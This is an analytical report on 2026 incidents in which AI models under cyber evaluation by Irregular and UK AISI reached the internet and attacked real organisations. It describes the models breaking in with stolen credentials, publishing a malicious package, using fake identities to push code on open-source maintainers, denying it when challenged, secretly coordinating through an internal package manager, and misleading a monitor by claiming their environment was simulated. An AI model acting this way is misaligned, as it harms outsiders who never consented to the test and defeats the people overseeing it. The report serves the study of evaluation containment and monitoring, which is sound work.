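The fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered later, happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the test, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. The model also found a way onto the internet, gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, changed the machine's settings to make it easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

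A working way to end the test might well have prevented the January incident. Anthropic later reran the research model from the point where its target had disappeared, this time with a command that let it end the test without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time.

OpenAI's case resembles the four Opus 4.7 runs. Its model mistook a real website for the imaginary target with the same name, got in through a basic weakness, and then found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI reported on 4 August that Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though Irregular had not finished its audit.

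Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that it guessed a password at a company with the same name as the test's fictional target. In two other runs, it searched the web, found credentials for two more companies in public repositories and used them. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly retrieved no information. Google has not named the model but told the Wall Street Journal that it was not the company's latest, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

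Much less is known about Meta's case. Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had compromised an outside system in an Irregular test. It said the model had neither escaped from a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That account is consistent with a model using an open connection, but it doesn't cover what the victim lost.

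The victims are hard to count because several developers' models may have attacked the same one. Irregular says different models targeted the domain with the shared name. Opus 4.7 found accounts there with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI models had left behind. The published reports describe about six organisations if Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models all hit the same company, and about eight if they hit three different ones. Neither figure includes Meta's case or the other systems that ran the malicious package.

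### The dates

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test unconnected with Irregular. The disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified its first three incidents by the next.

| Case | When it happened | Discovery | Notice between evaluator and developer | Notice to victims | Public disclosure |
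|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | 27 July; Anthropic had reached two of the three by 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | – | After discovery, no date given | Early September, by Anthropic |
| OpenAI | – | – | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August, by OpenAI |
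| Meta | – | – | Irregular told Meta in late July | – | First week of August, confirmed by Meta |
| Google | May 2026 | – | Irregular told Google in late July | By 18 September | 18 September, confirmed by Google after a Wall Street Journal report |

Irregular published its own account by mid-August. The order of the notices suggests that Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic and then checked its other customers' runs. The Irish Times reports instead that Irregular told Google after discovering the Hugging Face breach. The newspaper also places Irregular at the centre of that breach, but OpenAI's account contradicts this.

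Once Anthropic started looking, it took about a day to find three incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The January incident was discovered about seven months after the intrusion.

### Why nobody noticed

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular was looking for connections to outside addresses, because both thought there were none. An unexpected connection of this kind is much easier to recognise than an improper attack in a log full of proper ones. Anthropic says the two firms could have tested every possible route to the internet before the evaluations began, watched the runs live, or read the transcripts and network logs more carefully.

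The incidents were also rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Spot checks can miss break-ins at this rate even when a developer runs enough simulations to cause them regularly. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, someone who read 100 random logs would have about a 1% chance of seeing an incident, while a developer that ran 5,000 simulations before a release would have a 39% chance of causing at least one.

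Irregular does not say how many simulations this rate is based on. By August the firm knew of at least 11 runs, counting six at Anthropic, three at Google and one each at OpenAI and Meta. If the rate covers all of them, the firm must have run more than 110,000 advanced simulations. The rate may also vary widely between exercises, since most of the known runs seem to come from the one with the shared name.

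Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. According to Irregular, the real site with the shared name lacked several common protections, which helps explain why the models got in so easily and why nobody there noticed them.

Automated monitoring could have failed too, because the models' explanations were persuasive. Anthropic ran its existing offline monitor, which uses a language model to look for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

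By contrast, the monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had harmed a real company. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, so hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor is not a general solution.

The cyber filters in Anthropic's released products would have blocked all three incidents almost immediately, but they would also have stopped every legitimate run of the exercise, because they react to instructions to attack something.

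### What Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents to review the records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found the January incident in the omitted set.

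Anthropic discovered that its own search had missed some records while it was preparing for METR's review, before METR had begun its investigation. Having to hand over a complete set was apparently enough to make Anthropic notice the gap.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. These included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as records from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

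This result is much more reassuring than the July one, mainly because it doesn't depend on Anthropic guessing correctly which tests might have had internet access. It still depends on Claude's judgement in the second pass. If the reviewing model read the original models' reasoning, some explanations could have misled it, as Mythos 5's misled the offline monitor. But the reviewing model did find the Mythos 5 incident, the one case where we know a model's explanation misled a monitor.

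The phrase "similar or greater severity" also does not rule out less severe cases. Anthropic later reported some, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a police force a false tip about a murder through a web form, and Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The article does not connect these cases to Irregular.

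### Irregular's account and Anthropic's

Irregular and Anthropic agree that the models had internet access they should not have had. They disagree about how many exercises were at fault and what the incidents show about the models.

| Question | Irregular, August | Anthropic, July | Anthropic, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many exercises? | One, behind "the issue" | Three, each with its own scenario | Four |
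| Why was there internet access? | Unintended, though realistic tests sometimes need controlled access | A misunderstanding between the two firms, and a misconfiguration | A misconfiguration |
| What did the models believe? | That they were in a simulation | Mostly the same, "arguably reasonably" | What they wrote is a poor guide to what they believed |
| What does it reveal about the models? | Nothing notable about any particular one | Less about alignment than about operations | Recklessness and biased reasoning, worst in Mythos 5 |

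Irregular's statement that the issue came from a single scenario makes more sense if read narrowly, because it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account if it covers every incident. Irregular wrote that all the disclosures after 30 July concerned the same underlying issue, and that it would focus on the first incident in Anthropic's account, the one with the shared name. The exercise in that incident seems to explain OpenAI's case and, according to Engadget, all three of Gemini's intrusions.

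The shared name does not explain the rest of what happened to Anthropic. In the exercise with that name, Claude's machine had a direct internet connection. Mythos 5 and the research model were working on different exercises and reached the internet by other routes. Mythos 5 used credentials it found during its task, while the research model went through the machines it was meant to attack. The early version of Opus 4.6 used the same route as the research model in yet another exercise.

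"One underlying issue" is still defensible if it means that Irregular failed to control internet access across its test environment, but then the issue was not confined to one scenario. Renaming one fictional company and disconnecting one machine would not necessarily have closed the other routes. Irregular presumably did more than that, since it says it has dealt with all known issues and names internet access controls as the cause of most of what it found. But its account does not mention the package that Mythos 5 published, or any incident like it.

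The mismatch with Google's account is smaller. Irregular wrote that in one instance a model strayed to a site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials. Google says Gemini entered two companies' systems with credentials from public repositories. Irregular may have been describing another developer's run, or it may have counted the two companies as one instance.

The word "misconfiguration" does not fully explain why the connection existed. Anthropic also calls the cause a misunderstanding, which usually means two parties had different expectations. Irregular lists clearer communication about each test's set-up among its lessons, and points out that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can be unrealistic. One possibility is that Irregular had built some exercises to allow a limited connection while Anthropic assumed there was none and told its models so. But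 Anthropic says neither firm knew about the open access until July, so at least part of that access was a mistake.

### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that its models had acted on wrong information about where they were. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. In September the company withdrew much of this assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

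The main evidence comes from resampling, in which Anthropic restarted a model at a chosen point in the original run, often after changing what the model had just seen, and compared what it did next. The company also questioned the models partway through their runs and examined their internal activity, though it considers the results of that last method weak.

Mythos 5 did worst. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such evidence only three times, in about 1% of its actions. So it could usually recognise the real internet when it wasn't in the middle of a task. Once, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, but then convinced itself again that PyPI was simulated.

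Anthropic then tested whether stronger evidence would have stopped Mythos 5. Just before the model committed itself to the package, signs of a real connection raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. With or without those signs, it carried on outside the test environment in roughly 45% of reruns. It abandoned its original way of uploading the package in every rerun only when it received an explicit message that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

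These results are hard to reconcile with an honest mistake. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it thought the internet was fake, making it doubt this should have changed what it did. Anthropic calls one part of the problem biased reasoning: the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other part is recklessness, a readiness to continue the task even when this could do harm.

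Reminding Mythos 5 of the rules had a large effect that faded quickly. When Anthropic inserted a message limiting the task to the named systems, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the message came immediately before its next action, but in 40% if it had taken three turns since the message. A single sentence about scope at the start of a run lasting many hours might therefore do less than Anthropic hoped in July.

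Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real in 89% of its answers when Anthropic asked, but in 75% it also claimed to have permission. Evidence that the company was real made no difference to its behaviour. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read data. An explicit ban from the operator cut the share to zero. The operational explanation therefore fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, because an explicit rule, which nobody had given it, would probably have stopped the attack. But when Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always answered that it had none, so it could have worked this out without being told.

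The research model had been the good example in July. Anthropic reran it from the point where it recognised a real company, and it backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if the same tendencies kept it going every time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

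This also weakens Google's argument that, because Gemini stopped each time it realised it was in a real system, the incidents were not misalignment. Gemini stopped in all three incidents, which is a better record than Anthropic's. But Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about its research model and changed its mind after rerunning the decision. Google would need to do the same with Gemini before anyone could tell whether the stops were reliable. In all three incidents, Gemini had also used a guessed or stolen credential to get in before it stopped.

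Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The July account was therefore right about what allowed the models to get out, but it described what they did next too favorably. Anthropic also found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the exercise. It is less worried about the early version of Opus 4.6 than about the other models, mostly because that version kept trying to stop, though Anthropic has not studied its run in the same depth.

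Much of the evidence comes from a handful of transcripts, and language models did most of the grading. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Restarting a model mid-attack can also make it look worse, because it inherits the actions it had already taken.

### Why Mythos 5 behaved worst

Anthropic found no single cause, but it now regrets its choice between two versions of Mythos 5 that it had trained. One version's training included early versions of tasks designed to teach the model where to stop, for instance by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it for accepting that the task was impossible. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

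In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. The company now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour.

Newer models do better, but the problem is not solved. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in this test. The auditing system pushes models towards bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test.

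All of this is Anthropic's judgement of its own models. In September, Anthropic announced that METR had agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The Indian Express points out that METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic is separate from this investigation.

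### The total that Irregular would not give

On 7 August, a reporter for The Record asked Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only companies affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details". The spokesperson said there were no open issues, but would not explain whether this referred to faults in the test environment or to undisclosed incidents. Irregular also did not answer when asked whether it was still looking for further incidents. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, criticised the firm's silence at a time of public alarm about AI.

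Martin also objected to the firm's description of the incidents. The spokesperson had said they involved no sophisticated cyber action, whereas Anthropic had said Mythos 5 went to extensive lengths. Both can be true, since the individual steps were simple but the model was notably persistent. Still, calling the incidents unsophisticated makes them sound milder than they were.

Irregular already knew about Google at the time of that exchange, having told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat. An accurate answer to the reporter would therefore have been that at least one more company was involved. The public learned this from a newspaper about six weeks later. Google confirmed the report on Friday 18 September and said that it had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.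 Google said it had not announced the incidents because the model had done the companies no damage.

Irregular's own report added to the confusion. The firm said in the summary that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google had made none. Later in the report, it said only that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. Irregular also said it had no evidence that a customer's systems or data had been compromised. This offers little reassurance, because the companies that the models broke into were not its customers.

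Irregular had a reasonable motive for keeping quiet. It was still investigating, so any total might soon have proved wrong, as Anthropic's July count of three incidents did. Its customers also expected to decide what to disclose and when. Even a number alone could have breached that confidence, because Irregular works for so few large developers that "four" would have pointed to Google. Irregular could have avoided most of that difficulty by giving a provisional count of the organisations that the models had entered, without saying whose models they were.

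## Realistic tests and the problem of containment

A test is more realistic the closer the model's tools, information and obstacles are to those of a real attack. Realism can conflict with containment, which means keeping the model inside its test environment. The conflict is greatest over internet access. Attackers use the internet to download software, read about known weaknesses and research their targets, so a model that fails a test without internet access might have succeeded with it. But a model with access can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

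Other kinds of realism put nobody outside the test at risk. In December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a research company with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range lacked human defenders, cloud services and real users, but an evaluator could simulate all of these on a closed network. The internet is harder to simulate because much of its usefulness to an attacker comes from things the evaluator did not think of.

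### The case for a live connection

The argument for giving models live internet access in cyber tests has five premises:

1. A capability test should estimate the most that a skilled attacker could do with the model.
2. Skilled attackers use the internet.
3. Some models would therefore do worse in a sealed test than in a real attack.
4. No substitute for the live internet would make up the difference.
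5. The danger of underestimating a model outweighs the danger to outsiders from an open test.

Irregular relies on the first three when it calls controlled access "at times critical" for realistic evaluations. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also warns that a test without internet access may no longer represent a realistic risk, and that missing a dangerous capability could lead to bad high-stakes decisions.

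Sealed tests can still be informative even though attackers use the internet. If a model takes over a simulated network without a connection, it could presumably do so with one. A failure is ambiguous because the model might have succeeded with a connection. An evaluator could therefore start with sealed tests and consider a connection only for tasks that the model failed and where looking something up might have helped. The connection may also matter less as models improve. On Zero Energy, UK AISI saw models build or repair their own tools, which reduces the need to download other people's.

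Live internet access can also distort a result, so making a test more realistic for one purpose can make it worse for another. A model that looks up a known weakness has shown that it can use other people's discoveries, but it may not be able to find weaknesses itself. If it finds a published solution to the exercise, the result may reveal little about its hacking ability.

The last premise is the hardest to assess because it requires weighing a benefit to the public against a risk to particular people who have not consented. The balance also changes as models become more capable, because an accurate test becomes more valuable but the model can do more damage during it. UK AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

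### What could replace the live internet

An evaluator can build imitations of the external services an agent would use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes test environments that emulate these services, as well as "mock worlds" of synthetic websites, documents and emails. A model can then try to deceive a simulated software developer without affecting a real one. UK AISI used this approach when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack open-source projects.

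A model may notice that a service is an imitation. After a joint exercise with institutes in other countries, UK AISI advised making tasks and tools realistic, partly to reduce this risk. An imitation also contains only what its builder included, so it can miss a route into a system that nobody had anticipated, which is a drawback in a test meant to reveal unexpected abilities.

Recorded web pages preserve more of the internet's variety. *FutureSim* (2026) uses them to test how well agents adapt to and forecast world events. The agents search a stored collection of news articles, and the software shows them only those published up to the simulated date. It also blocks every outside connection except the one to the company that runs the model. This is meant to stop agents from looking up the future, but the same design would protect outsiders in a hacking test. An agent could still do research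 and, if the evaluator stored copies of common tools, download them, but it could not do anything that requires a response from an outside computer, such as opening an account or probing a service.

A tightly filtered connection gives a model some live internet access. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices that include a strict allowlist (the only addresses an agent may reach) and a monitored gateway for the traffic, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the agencies' term.) But useful sites often let users upload material as well as download it. A model could find a tool on GitHub, where programmers share code, but it could also submit malicious code to a stranger's project there.

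Agents can communicate even through a software repository inside the developer's own network. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the OpenAI agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face had used OpenAI's internal package manager as a message board for weeks, sharing credentials and assignments. OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, but the agents recreated it by another method. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) says more generally that combining several kinds of test environment can fill a gap in the evidence but can also open a new path across the containment boundary.

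None of these substitutes reproduces the whole internet, but together they provide much of what an attacker needs. It is therefore plausible that a few tests need a live connection, but this is a weak reason for open access by default. UK AISI's most serious incident happened in a test where a substitute might have been enough.

### UK AISI's open test

The incident took place from 25 to 28 July 2026, during a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, whereas at Irregular a connection had been left open by accident. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute did this, and switched off the developers' cyber filters, to measure what the models could do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. The report also gives a narrower reason for the internet access, which was to let agents download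 the tools they needed. A stored collection of tools, or a download-only connection, might have met that need.

UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
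| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent was looking for an indirect way into the range. According to a diagram from the institute's technical report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent apparently mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious change to the project's code, invented people to vouch for the change, and wrote to the real maintainers under false identities. When someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account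 to post a supposedly independent review. The diagram's timeline covers 34.5 hours.

A human maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code tested it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. UK AISI found no harm but said that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance. The institute's containment protected its own systems, which no agent attacked, but gave the maintainers no comparable protection.

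### A credential shared between developers' models

Sol's run shows another problem with an open connection. An agent running another developer's model had left a GitHub token, which works somewhat like a password, where anyone could read it. OpenAI reports that Sol found the token and used it to investigate whether a machine inside the range was checking GitHub for updates. Sol also tried to recover an account and registered other accounts with outside companies. In a second unsanctioned action, Sol put attack code on a server in its own test environment and made the server reachable from the internet, but the set-up did not work.

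OpenAI does not name the other developer, but it was almost certainly Anthropic, because UK AISI found unsanctioned actions by only these two models. According to UK AISI, one agent had also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and telling them how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used some of this material.

Evaluators normally separate runs so that each one is a fresh attempt. Here each agent had its own machine, but the internet undermined the separation because agents could leave material there that others could find. An evaluator who counted Sol's run as independent evidence about Sol would be partly measuring what another model had left behind. Deleting the test machine after each run would not have prevented this, because the material was on someone else's website.

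### What the models were and were not told

UK AISI told the models to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, break into three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. UK AISI intended attacks on anything outside the range to be off limits.

But the instructions did not explain how the models could use the internet. They contained no ban on deceiving people and no advice to take care with anyone who might be real. UK AISI had not thought such instructions necessary, partly because it was testing models with ordinary alignment training rather than "helpful-only" versions, which lack much of the restraint that training provides. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the security expert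 Bruce Schneier's view that the models clearly exceeded the assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions."

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made matters worse by leading the agent to believe, wrongly, that the exercise had no solution within the permitted scope. The agent could then give up or break a rule, and a hacking test strongly encourages it to keep trying.

Some observers think the outcome needs little explanation. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that people had asked a system to hack and it had hacked. This is a fair criticism of the test's design, but it is a weaker explanation for why an agent would edit its earlier activity to look harmless after a stranger challenged it, or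 why some agents broke the rules when a legitimate solution was available.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice, though he thought UK AISI should have had dedicated monitoring from the start. Apollo is also an evaluator, so his opinion is well informed but perhaps sympathetic to UK AISI.

### How monitoring caught it

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. UK AISI then declared an incident and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

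That was a quick response to the alert, but the activity had begun as early as 25 July. UK AISI was also somewhat lucky that the agent used Tor, which stands out on an institutional network. Visits to GitHub were a normal part of the test, so the monitoring might have missed the activity for longer if the agent had kept to ordinary connections.

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. He is right that live monitoring would have helped in every case. However, monitoring can detect an attack on an outsider only after it has begun, so it cannot replace a boundary.

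### The practices Anthropic now asks for

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic had found that it relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks these organisations for several layers and says it follows the same practices internally.

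By default, a cyber evaluation should have no internet access. The only outside connection should go to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the test environment. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its declared scope. So the practices still allow internet access for the sake of realism, but an evaluator now has to justify it for each test.

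The evaluator should verify the settings before every evaluation. Anthropic also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses in the environment, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. People should closely supervise this search, which should run without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox (an isolated computing environment). If the model gets out, it should stop and report the escape. Anthropic recommends a long search because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a weakness that appears once in 1,000 attempts would probably not show up in ten.

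The Zero Energy exercise shows why reading a configuration isn't enough. UK AISI built the exercise with the security company SpecterOps, and NCSC helped review its security design. Even so, a router fault let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to block access. This made the exercise easier than UK AISI intended, so checking the settings protects the accuracy of the results as well as outsiders.

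Evaluators should also confirm that a task is solvable in principle, and tell the model which targets, actions and parts of the network are permitted. Anthropic wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of statements like "You do not have internet access." If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies but the statement is false, as happened at Irregular.

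A monitor should check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the scope of the exercise as the test runs. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic's own version blocks an out-of-scope action before it takes effect.

### Changes at UK AISI, OpenAI and Irregular

UK AISI committed to much the same measures in its incident report. It promised to extend the fine-grained network controls it already used in other evaluations to its cyber ranges, where staff would now have to justify internet access. It also promised live monitoring and checks that each task could be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from NCSC and could resume most of its evaluations.

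OpenAI's review of outside testing covers several subjects, including isolation and the handling of credentials. OpenAI also promised to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices. Its August announcement lists questions to settle, while Anthropic's document contains rules that an evaluator could follow immediately.

Irregular said it would recheck its environments and invented names before each run, expand human review and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised an open white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* noted that the firm gave no publication date. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected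 that Irregular had named nobody responsible for the corrections and set no criteria for outsiders to verify them. He also said that rechecking names helps only if a matching domain appeared after Irregular had designed the test. That seems too strict, since a second check could also catch a domain that the first had missed, provided it was a better check.

Governments have since recommended further precautions. In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, which recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsals of emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The US practices recommend single-use infrastructure and canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them.

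The table sets the known causes against these practices.

| Known cause | Practice | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental internet connection, at Irregular | No internet by default; check the settings before every evaluation | Unknown flaws in the sandbox; settings that change during a run |
| Deliberately open connection, at UK AISI | Justify each connection; allow only listed addresses through a monitored gateway | Harm to people who use the permitted sites |
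| Invented company name that matched a real one | Recheck names before every run | Similar names; real projects that a model wrongly connects with the task |
| False statement that there was no internet | Phrase the limit as an instruction | A model that ignores the instruction or reasons its way around it |
| No rules on how to use the internet | State the permitted targets, actions and networks | Harmful actions that nobody thought to exclude |
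| Task that seemed impossible | Confirm that the intended solution works | A target that fails during the run; a task that is solvable but too hard for the model |
| Nobody watching the run | Live monitor that can end it | Harm from a single action that the monitor misreads |
| Credential left in public | Short-lived credentials; single-use infrastructure | Accounts that a model opens with outside companies |

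The main argument for using several practices at once is that most of these gaps are in different places. A model that ignores an instruction may still have no network connection, and a model that finds a connection may still trigger the monitor. But the practices can fail together, because an evaluator who misunderstands what a test involves can repeat the mistake in the network settings, the instructions and the monitor's description of the scope.

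Unknown software flaws are the hardest gap to close. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models used one to escape a sealed sandbox, so even a correct configuration doesn't guarantee containment. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the evaluation environment is part of the threat, not neutral test equipment. Evaluators testing a model with strong hacking abilities should expect that it may attack the test environment too.

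### Whether the precautions change the result

Stricter instructions change a model's behaviour. In UK AISI's simulation, a more explicit ban on internet use almost eliminated GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks. How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Clear limits on what a model may do usually have little effect on a test of its capability. A model that can break into the simulated company should still be able to do so after the evaluator tells it to leave everyone else alone. Limits matter more when the forbidden action is part of the skill being tested. UK AISI describes deceiving people as a recognised part of hacking, so a model that obeys a ban on deception may look less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands. The evaluator can instead test deception on simulated people.

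A test of propensity is more sensitive to the instructions. Customers often write vague instructions, and a model that behaves well under a carefully drafted list of limits may behave badly under vague ones. Schneier compares the models to a genie that grants a wish in an unexpected way, and doubts that better prompts can prevent this in general. If he is right, an evaluator who tests only with excellent prompts will miss bad behavior that matters in ordinary use.

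Automatic stops create a scoring problem similar to the one METR had with cheating. Suppose a model attempts an exercise 100 times. It succeeds within the rules in 30 runs and fails in 50, and the monitor stops the other 20. The success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts stopped runs as failures and 37.5% if it discards them. If the model would have solved the exercise legitimately in every stopped run, the rate would have been 50%. Reporting the number of stopped runs alongside the score lets readers work out this range.

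False alarms can distort the results further, especially on long tasks. A monitor that wrongly stopped one legitimate action in 1,000 would end about 10% of rule-abiding runs lasting 100 actions, but about 63% of those lasting 1,000. The model would then appear worse at long attacks than it is. Ordinary monitoring software would have a far higher error rate. Overcautious monitoring is less of a problem when transcripts are reviewed after a test. The US standards agency NIST found it useful to search transcripts for cheating with oversensitive automated reviewers, then remove the false alarms by hand. Doing the same during a test would require pausing the run until a person could check each alarm.

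Stopping a run also prevents evaluators from seeing what the model would have done next. UK AISI would not have learned that Mythos 5 would invent a supporter and deny wrongdoing if the run had ended at the first malicious proposal. That information was valuable, but obtaining it harmed real maintainers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends keeping two sandboxes, one to see whether an agent attempts unsafe actions and another to see whether someone can induce it to bypass its controls. Evaluators could similarly measure capability in a sealed range with explicit limits and automatic stops, and propensity in a full simulation with ordinary instructions. The simulation would not need stops because it would involve no real people.

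This would mean more work for evaluators who already have only a few days per model, and models might again recognise that they are in a simulation. On 23 October UK AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted its supply-chain attack. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. The improvement could be due to better training or to greater awareness of being evaluated. A live test might help settle the question, but it would again put outsiders at risk.

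## How one evaluator's fault reaches several developers

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is the failure of two or more parts of a system because of the same fault. For example, if a plant has two reliable backup generators in one basement, a single flood can stop both, so the second adds much less safety than its own record suggests. Similarly, when several developers rely on the same evaluator, one fault at the evaluator can spoil all their tests, however careful each developer is.

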